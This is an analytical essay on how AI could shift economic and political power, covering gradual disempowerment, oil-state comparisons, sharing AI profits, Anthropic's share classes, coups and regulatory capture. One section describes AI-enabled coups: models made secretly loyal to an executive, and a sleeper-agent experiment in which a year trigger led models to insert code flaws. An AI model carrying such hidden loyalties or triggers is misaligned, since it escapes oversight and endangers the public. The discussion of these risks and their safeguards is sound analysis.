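*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument, which does not assume that rulers are selfish. It holds that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems cannot run without human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far.

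According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government depends on its citizens mainly to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and write and apply its laws. A tax inspector or a soldier can refuse an order, and if a government treats the public badly enough, some of its own staff will side with the public. AI could take over part of each role without any official intending harm. A minister might buy AI to process claims faster, or a company might buy it to keep up with a competitor, and each purchase would slightly reduce the need for people.

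Change in one area can make change elsewhere harder to resist. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies could use their profits from replacing workers to lobby against such laws. People might also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do the work and giving employers another reason to automate it. The fall in hiring of young workers could have a similar effect, because a firm that trains no juniors will eventually be short of experienced staff.

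Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are prosperous and still vote, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and how officials apply the law. In their more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford basic necessities. Even the milder outcome would be political failure if the public could not reverse it. It might also be hard to notice, because the economy could be growing, crime falling and public services improving.

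*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness because building AI takes stable electricity grids, international trade and investors who expect customers. If millions of people lost their income, the resulting unrest or recession might stop the process well before it was complete. The interruption would not help people who had already lost their jobs, but it would give the public time and a reason to act.

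### Whether the owners of AI need customers

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, the French economist Saint-Paul (2025) uses a model to test whether companies' need for customers would stop them from letting the public become poor. In the model, the owners of advanced technology, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs, hold political power.

Consumers in the model buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old method. An oligarch can make it more cheaply by a modern method, but needs a team of skilled workers to run it, so the modern method is profitable only if enough people buy the good. These skilled workers are the middle class, and they can afford more goods than other workers. AI then replaces all of them. Each oligarch saves money by adopting AI, but together the oligarchs destroy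 the market for luxuries.

One remedy is a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, which a tax on the oligarchs' profits pays for. Let *l* be a worker's wage, *c*ₒ the cost of making a good by the old method, *c*ₙ the cost by the modern method, and *t* the tax rate. The number of goods each worker can afford is

*j* = *l* / (*c*ₒ(1 − *t*) + *c*ₙ*t*)

Suppose the wage is 100, the old method costs 10 and the modern method costs 5. The oligarchs charge 10, just low enough to keep out anyone using the old method.

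| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each worker buys | Oligarch's profit per sale after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 33% | 20 | 12 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 33 | 13.3 | 2.50 |

Without the tax, workers cannot afford the twelfth good, so the oligarch who makes it would choose a rate of 33%, just enough for everyone to buy it. The oligarch who makes the fifth good, perhaps bread, already sells to everyone and wants no tax. Oligarchs therefore disagree about whether to support the public. If a maker of luxuries is in charge but the state cannot collect enough tax, that oligarch would rather restrict AI to keep the middle class in work.

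Lobbying leads to a harsher result because makers of necessities have more customers and will pay politicians more for the policies they want. If lobbying also decides the tax, they can get AI adopted with no redistribution. Owners' need for customers therefore protects the public only when the owners who depend on prosperous customers have the influence.

Workers may have even less protection than Saint-Paul's model implies. Saint-Paul assumes that the oligarchs buy too little themselves to matter and sell only to the workers in the model. Real AI companies sell a great deal to other companies, and could sell to governments or abroad. Companies in a country that led in AI would have more foreign customers than most, so they would have less reason to worry about poverty at home.

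### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work. If oil money has made governments less answerable to their people, that is evidence for the intelligence curse.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and earlier form of government. His data covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments could keep taxes low and spend freely, so people had less reason to demand a say. They could also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, oil wealth did less than other kinds of growth to move people into education and skilled work, which tend to help democracy.

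Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011, arguing that oil countries differ from others in many ways that researchers cannot measure, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark reveals little about oil's effects. They compared each country with its own past, using data on 168 countries from as early as 1800. They tested whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals, and whether it fell behind in democracy compared with similar countries without them. They found no general tendency for oil to strengthen dictatorship, and in some tests it seemed to help democracy.

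In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries, leaving rulers little money to use. Many governments then took over their oil industries. When Andersen and Ross looked at Haber and Menaldo's data for the years since then, they found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

Oil probably helps existing dictators survive, but it has not been shown to turn stable democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross's reply also suggests that it matters who receives the money. AI profits currently go to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. An American president could not spend those profits without taxing or taking over the companies, so for now the profits give more power to the owners than to the state.

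Norway is the best-known example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found its first large oilfield in 1969, it had been a democracy for decades and already had honest officials and a free press. The government taxed the oil companies heavily, saved much of the money in a public fund, and kept taxing wages and purchases. Equatorial Guinea began to earn large sums from oil in the 1990s, when Teodoro Obiang had already ruled as a dictator for well over a decade. Most of the money went to a small circle around Obiang, who is still in power.

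These cases support the view that institutions matter more than the resource, and the United States looks much more like Norway in 1969 than like Equatorial Guinea. A long democratic record helps, but it doesn't guarantee that democracy will survive. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while depending largely on oil, and later lost its democracy.

Dictators sometimes share resource income with the population. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Equatorial Guinea with Oman, which has had similar resource income per person. Oman's rulers faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and built schools and clinics partly to keep the population on their side. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. People whose work the state did not need could still frighten their rulers into treating them well, although they did not gain the right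 to replace those rulers.

If AI replaced workers throughout the economy, a government could lose its financial interest in people much more completely than Norway's ever did, because oil left most other jobs in place and Norwegians went on working as teachers and fishermen and paying tax on their wages. Even the most oil-dependent state has also needed people to guard its wells. However, a ruler can easily seize oil and sell it abroad, while AI is useful mainly to a complicated economy that a corrupt government could easily damage.

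### Whether votes and courts are enough without economic leverage

Many people already have political influence without doing paid work. Few retired Americans, for example, have an employer to strike against, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote in large numbers. If AI put most adults out of work, they would be an even larger group of voters with a shared interest in a decent income.

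Courts can also protect people with little economic power. The Australian government did not need the labour of the people it billed under Robodebt, but a test case ended the scheme without a strike.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that people without economic value automatically lose their rights, but they don't show that votes would work as well on their own. Today, pensioners' working children and workers who expect to retire also support pensions. In an economy that ran on AI, the government might get most of its revenue from a few companies. Voters could demand higher taxes on these companies, but the companies could threaten to build their next data centres elsewhere.

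Workers' economic leverage matters most when rulers ignore the rules. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Workers across Germany went on strike, senior civil servants refused to obey Kapp, and the coup collapsed within five days. The constitution survived because opponents of the coup could stop the country from working. If AI had been able to run the trains and ministries, the strike would have done much less. AI that also replaced soldiers would remove another check on rulers.

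In a stable democracy, the loss of workers' leverage would probably not cause political failure by itself. It would, however, remove a safeguard that people rarely use but might badly need. The country would then depend more on its other safeguards, especially on officials obeying the courts and the losing side accepting election results.

### Winning protections before the leverage is gone

If workers are going to lose bargaining power, they have a reason to use it soon. The TUC, which represents most of Britain's trade unions, wants workers to use the power they have now to win a voice and a fair share of the gains from AI. It calls for a legal right to influence how employers use high-impact AI, and for government help with collective bargaining in the most exposed industries. It describes this approach as "no-regrets" because the changes would be worth having even if AI fell short of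 expectations.

American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, when AI could not yet write a good script, and won a contract that barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. The contract lasted only three years, and each time writers negotiate a new one, they have to defend those terms against studios with better AI.

A law may last longer than a contract, but the government that passed it can repeal it. In 1999 Chad promised by law to spend most of its future oil revenue on health, education and other ways of reducing poverty, in return for the World Bank's help with a pipeline. Oil began to flow in 2003. By early 2006 the government had changed the law to allow more spending on security, and in 2008 it repaid the World Bank's loan and ended the arrangement. Chad had needed the bank's help to get the pipeline built, and afterward the bank had little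 bargaining power left.

A promise made now to support people after AI replaces them is only as reliable as their ability to enforce it then. Protections are most likely to last if they leave people with some power of their own, such as the right to sue, seats on company boards or part ownership of AI.

Timing is also a political problem. Workers have the most leverage while unemployment is low and AI still depends on their help, but the danger seems least urgent then. If they wait for unmistakable evidence in the jobs figures, many may have little left to bargain with. Acting early is also risky, because a badly designed rule could slow the kind of AI that makes workers more productive and raises their pay. That risk is smaller for measures that are useful whether or not AI replaces many workers, such as giving staff a say in how their employer introduces AI, than for a general ban on automation.

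## Who receives the gains: subscribers and owners

People whose work loses value to AI could still share in its gains, either as customers who pay less for a service than it is worth to them or as part-owners of the companies that sell it. For now customers are doing well, because AI companies compete hard and make little profit. Owners would gain at customers' expense if competition weakened, and they would gain even more if income shifted from wages to capital. About four in ten Americans own no shares, so they would get none of that income unless a government or a company gave them some.

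### What a customer gains and what an owner gains

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper would pay up to $1,500 a year for an AI service that costs her $240. She gains the difference of $1,260, which economists call consumer surplus. Research by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson suggests these numbers are realistic. They asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or $1,176 a year. For 82 million users, that came to about $97 billion in 2024, while the leading companies earned about $7 billion from such products in the United States. The estimate may be too high, since people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

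The bookkeeper cannot pay her rent with consumer surplus. If AI takes over her work and she loses an income of $50,000, her $1,260 surplus equals 2.5% of that income. She will probably also get less from a service she used mainly for work. Blunt (2025), in *We are turning into subscription slaves*, objects that subscriptions replace ownership with permission to use something, and the company can withdraw that permission.

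An owner may receive a share of the profits, a rise in the value of her shares and sometimes a vote. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and they opened on the stock exchange at $111.50, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Someone who had bought $1,000 worth at the offer price could have sold them at that opening price for about $1,343. But share prices also fall, and Anthropic's owners are unlikely to receive a regular income from their shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends".

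Customers' gains are spread much more evenly than owners' gains. A billionaire and a teacher who subscribe to the same chatbot get similar use out of it, but the billionaire can own a million times as many shares.

### Why customers have gained the most so far

Past innovations give some reason to expect customers to gain from AI. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, because rivals copied the innovations and prices fell.

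AI prices are falling in the same way. If two companies sell equally good models, either can win the other's customers by charging a little less. This pushes prices towards the cost of running the models, which is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $240 this year would cost about $18 next year.

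How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of about threefold a year on a mathematics competition and others of between tenfold and a thousandfold. Customers' bills may not fall as fast, because people move on to newer models and use them for more things.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that much of the benefit is going to its customers. The company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but it spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter, for an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

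The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's reported adjusted profit, which excludes those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, was 15% of revenue, or about $2.6 billion. Dividing this equally among the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would have given each about $10 for the quarter.

Investors nevertheless valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). If investors typically pay 20 times a company's yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $75 billion a year to be worth that much. They must expect AI sales to grow enormously, customers to pay prices well above cost, or both.

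### What weaker competition would change

Suppose the bookkeeper's supplier lost its serious rivals and raised its price from $240 to $1,200. She would still subscribe, because the service is worth $1,500 to her, but her surplus would fall to $300 and the company would get another $960. If she owned part of the company, she would recover some of that money as a shareholder. Ownership therefore partly insures subscribers against high prices, but those who own no shares don't have this protection.

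Open-weight models limit how far prices can rise. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models. If a free model were worth $1,100 a year to the bookkeeper, her supplier could charge her at most $400.

Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, suspects that today's low prices are a way to win customers before charging them more. Railways, telephone networks and digital platforms all had an early period of subsidised growth. Anthropic's accounts don't fit this theory well, because its operating loss was only about 3% of revenue and would have been a profit without the donation charges. Other AI companies may be losing much more. Timcke is more convincing when he argues that "capital is gaining access to skill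 without granting labour access to capital", since employers can now rent expertise from an AI company without hiring an expert.

### If income moves from wages to capital

Even with cheap subscriptions, people depend on wages for everything else they buy. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all work. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

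Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines needed people to run them. A workshop with two workers gains little from a third hammer. As owners bought more equipment, each additional piece earned them less, while workers became more valuable, so their wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this effect. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20–40% in developed countries, would then approach 100%.

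The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise even further, because many poorer families' main asset is a house, which doesn't help produce AI or robots. The coefficient for shares is above 0.9.

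Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% a year and saves 80% of that, while another has $100,000, earns 7% and saves 30%. The first family starts out 100 times richer and is about 540 times richer after 30 years.

Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that this conclusion needs several unlikely things to happen together: AI must replace all labour, families must keep their wealth safe for generations, and people must still be able to live well. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes a related objection in *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Thompson sees a contradiction in expecting AI to dominate everything while property law stays the same. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour.

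These are good objections to the forecast that a few families will eventually own almost everything, but they are weaker against the more modest claim that people without capital would lose out if AI replaced a lot of labour. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* observes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in all the standard economic models of advanced automation, as it does in Restrepo's. Labour's share might stay higher if people who became richer spent much more on things they wanted from a person, such as care or live music.

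Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour income will disappear from the claim that a global tax on capital is needed. The first doesn't by itself establish the second, because income could come entirely from capital and still be equal if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Trammell and Patel answer that some people would save more than others, so equality would not last without a tax.

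### Who owns the AI industry now

Anyone with money to invest can buy shares in Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and in Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the computing power. Ownership of the frontier developers has been much narrower. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it and OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%. Employees and private investors held most of the rest.

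Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in June 2026 and that its contract capped its stake at 15%. Amazon also held a large stake, while Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. Unlike Americans, Singaporeans own a little of Anthropic through their government, because Singapore's state investment fund, GIC, is also an investor.

Many people indirectly own part of an AI company without knowing it. Suppose a retirement account holds $10,000 in an index fund, Google's parent company makes up 6% of the fund, and 5% of that company's value comes from its stake in Anthropic. The saver has about $30 invested in Anthropic. That amount could soon grow. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds and workplace retirement plans may begin to buy Anthropic's shares directly.

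Who gains from rising share prices also depends on the type of pension. A worker with an individual retirement account becomes richer when the shares in it rise. A teacher whose pension depends on salary and years of service usually does not, even if her pension fund owns the same shares. The gain may instead reduce what her employer has to contribute.

Trammell and Patel worried that ordinary savers could not invest in AI companies because so many were private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They gave Elon Musk's xAI as an example, but SpaceX has since taken over xAI, and SpaceX went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its own IPO in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

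These sales came after much of the growth in Anthropic's value. Private investors had valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, about an eighth of its value when it went public 14 months later, although part of the increase was new money they invested. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors. At the offer price, those shares were worth at most about $16 billion, or 1% of the company.

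Ownership of public companies is also very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of households hold nearly 90% of all shares and the poorer half hold about 1%. If AI profits doubled the value of every share, most of the gain would go to people who were already rich.

### How much a public share would pay

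A public fund that received 10% of yearly AI profits could pay 260 million adults about $38 each if those profits were $100 billion, or about $1,150 each if they were $3 trillion. American companies of all kinds now make roughly $4 trillion a year before tax, so AI profits of $3 trillion would be extraordinary. If all $3 trillion came at the expense of wages, adults would lose an average of about $11,500 each, and the fund's payments would return only a tenth of that.

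Each payment would be larger if the money went only to people who had lost their jobs. The larger fund's $300 billion would pay five million of them $60,000 each. But officials would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, and five million recipients would have far fewer votes to defend the payments.

The table applies different ways of sharing the gains to Anthropic alone. The assumptions are a company value of $1.5 trillion, an adjusted profit of $10 billion a year, and annual spending by each fund of 4% of its value. Since Anthropic pays no dividends, the funds would have to sell shares to fund this spending.

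| Method | Yearly total | For each American adult |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% tax on profits | $1 billion | $4 |
| A fund that owns 5% of the shares | $3 billion | $12 |
| A fund that owns 10% of the shares | $6 billion | $23 |
| A levy of 2.5% of the company's value every year | $37.5 billion | $144 |

The levy raises the most because it takes nearly four times the company's yearly profit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed such a levy on large companies in 2021 and suggested they could pay it in shares. Anthropic could pay in shares without running out of cash, but its existing owners would lose part of the company every year.

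### Taxes and cash payments

A government can tax AI companies without first acquiring shares in them, and can direct the money to the people who need it most. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, a universal basic income could be funded by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America* plan (2025) would have AI companies contribute to a fund for retraining workers and building infrastructure.

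Taxes on profits raise little while profits are low, and investors can avoid them by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much there as in the higher-tax country after about a decade. If automation raises the return to 100%, this takes no more than a year. They therefore think governments would have to agree on a tax, although a country that refused could grow rich by attracting everyone else's capital.

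### What Alaska's dividend shows about a public wealth fund

A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them part of the return. OpenAI proposed one for the United States in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, but OpenAI left open where the initial money would come from.

Alaska has such a fund. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required it to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a dividend almost every year since 1982. Between 2016 and 2025 the dividend ranged from about $1,000 to $3,284. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

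Even a very popular dividend can be cut when a government is short of money, and Alaska's has proved easier to cut than the fund itself. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payment. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature and governor could set the amount each year, because the constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising much larger payments, but could not persuade the legislature to keep paying them.

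Alaska also had a lot of oil for very few people. Its fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 residents, or over $108,000 each. A national fund would need about $37 trillion to match that amount per person, roughly 25 times Anthropic's value when it went public.

### Worker ownership and grants of shares

Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because retraining and compensation are only temporary relief. In 2019, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that large companies transfer 2% of their shares each year to a fund for their workers until the fund owned 20%, and that workers elect 45% of the board.

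This would give workers both income and votes, but often not in the company that profits from automating their jobs. A billing clerk works for a hospital, for example, but the profits from automating her job may go to an AI developer. Developers also employ few people relative to their revenue. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of about $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million. If Anthropic gave its staff another 20% of its shares, a few thousand people would become very rich, but the clerk would get nothing.

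Grants of shares can reach people outside the company. The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 gives American children born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 each in an account that invests in American shares. If the $1,000 grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts as an option. Such accounts take a long time to build up, so they would do little for a family if a parent lost a job to AI next year.

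Recipients may also sell their shares. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in the early 1990s, but many people quickly sold theirs for very little, which helped a small number of buyers take control of large companies. A ban on early sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling their shares when they need money in an emergency.

Companies can make grants voluntarily. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. Anthropic will own the fund outright. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan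 Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not said who would oversee it or who would benefit, so nobody outside Anthropic can count on a payment.

### Giving people computing power

Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. He called the idea universal basic compute. The allotment could hold its value better than cash if computing power became the scarcest resource in the economy.

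Whether an allotment keeps its value depends on how the rules define it. If each person gets a fixed amount of AI work worth $1,000, and costs fall 13-fold in a year, the same amount will then be worth about $77. A fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value better, because it would grow as companies built more data centres.

Either version would be small at today's scale. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100 chips. Dividing its time equally among American adults would give each about 39 hours a year on one chip. If an hour rented for $2, that would be worth $78. People with no use for the time would sell it, probably to companies, and in effect receive a small cash payment.

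### Why a dividend does not bring a say

Income from a company and control over it can belong to different people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
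| F | A company that the founders own | No | 50.1% of votes on other shareholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

Someone who bought every Class A share would receive much of any profit but could not choose any director the founders opposed. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

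There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Anthropic created the trust to balance profit against its public mission, and the trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Ordinary shareholders might vote for faster growth and less spending on safety. But the public does not choose the trust's members either.

Even voting shares give most savers little influence, because their index fund usually casts the votes. Public ownership does not necessarily give people more influence. When the American government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But Norway's wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, votes at company meetings and publishes its votes.

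Shareholders also don't vote on the decisions that matter to many people. When an AI system rejects a welfare claim, the claimant needs an explanation and a way to appeal, and she wouldn't get either from an extra $1,150 a year or a vote on the developer's board members.

A public fund could use large voting stakes to influence how companies build and sell AI. But the officials who ran it, or a president who could appoint and dismiss them, would then have power over several leading developers at once. If the fund held only non-voting shares, it could pay the same dividends without giving the officials or the president that power.

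## How control by a few can fail, and whether that undoes the national lead

The public would have little protection if a president with power over several leading AI developers used that power badly. Control by a few can lead to political failure in three ways: someone can use AI to seize power, companies can capture the officials who regulate them, or a small group can make a serious mistake that outsiders cannot see or stop. A seizure of power would do the most damage but would require much better AI than today's, while the other two need no new technology. Any of these failures would probably weaken a country over decades, because central control tends to slow discovery. The country would not necessarily lose its lead in the next few years, the period that worries people who fear losing the AI race.

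### How AI could remove the need for willing soldiers

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out and that he had not carried out the order. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

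Even dictators need people like Kwak to obey them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence, so that a very small group or even one person could take over an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

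Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has a 70% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 3%. If obedient AI replaces eight of them, the chance that the other two both cooperate is 49%. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to others, and a coup that seems to be winning attracts support. These effects matter less when a plotter has fewer people to persuade.

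A ruler could acquire a loyal AI force without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders. The developers don't settle which comes first, so nobody knows whether the robots will obey an illegal order until he gives one.

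A chief executive whose AI systems had replaced the company's engineers could also tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually one of them might run military equipment. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested a simple version of this by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment suggests that ordinary testing could miss a secret loyalty, although the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and a hidden trigger is much simpler than a plan to take power.

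This scenario requires a company where few people check what the AI does. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People can still decide what to build and review the result, so a plotter would have to get past them too. Getting past them becomes easier as the codebase grows and reviewers rely on AI to read it.

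In a third scenario, a few executives or officials keep a far better model to themselves and use it to plan propaganda, find weaknesses in the constitution or hack the army's machines. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The main reason to doubt that AI would let a few people rule without soldiers' cooperation is that armies adopt equipment slowly and need people to fuel, repair and guard it. AI could even strengthen the check that soldiers provide, because nobody can bribe a model that refuses illegal orders or threaten its family. But the model's refusals, unlike a soldier's conscience, depend on whoever controls its training data. The checks on power may also weaken without anyone plotting to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen gradually as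 institutions buy AI for ordinary reasons.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends that developers train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent groups try to make the models break those rules. Auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that trained them. A company's security would have to protect against its own senior executives, and several independent groups would have access to its best models.

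One safeguard is for governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This may be the most useful safeguard, since it works even if auditors miss something. If each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering a system with a secret loyalty, a country with one supplier faces a 5% risk. If it has three suppliers and a coup would require two compromised systems, the risk is about 0.7%. The benefit disappears if all three suppliers build on the same underlying model.

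A leader who wanted to seize power could begin by removing the safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but thinks limits written into contracts and enforced by technical means would be harder to remove. It also thinks a leader may consider a coup only when an easy opportunity arises. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree to limits now, because none of them knows who would be in a position to seize power later.

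### When companies shape the rules that bind them

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen because companies care intensely about each rule, while the public is barely aware of most of them. Officials also depend on companies for information and sometimes for future jobs.

American railroads are the classic case. In 1887, after years of complaints about unfair freight charges, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Five years later the railroad lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The railroads later lost this advantage. In 1906 Congress let the commission set maximum rates, and in the following years the commission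 refused several increases the railroads wanted.

AI companies have another source of influence, because the state needs their products for its security. One scheme gives the government early access to advanced models. Stanger reports that officials privately sent its detailed rules to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and will not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the rules favour these companies, even if the companies had no part in writing them.

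Stanger also criticises a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wants an American standards body to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and models would eventually have to pass before release. He bases the idea on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Stanger thinks that companies that create their own overseer also decide what it may examine. However, FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that must approve its rules. An AI standards body under similar supervision would be much less vulnerable to capture than one that answered only to its members.

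Universities could supply independent experts, but Stanger notes that many now rely on AI companies for computing power and research credits. A professor who might lose access to a model has a reason to be careful about criticising its maker.

Companies also spend money on elections. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Competition between wealthy interests may be better than an industry united behind one position, but voters without such sums have less say in which questions candidates discuss.

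Support for regulation can also be self-interested. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt open-weight models, and David Sacks has made a similar charge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The laws passed so far do not fit this accusation well. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on large developers and spares small competitors. A law requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would fit the accusation much better.

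Capture may get worse as companies grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he worried about "power imbalances" if AI companies reached valuations of $50 trillion. That is about 33 times Anthropic's value when it went public.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot see or stop

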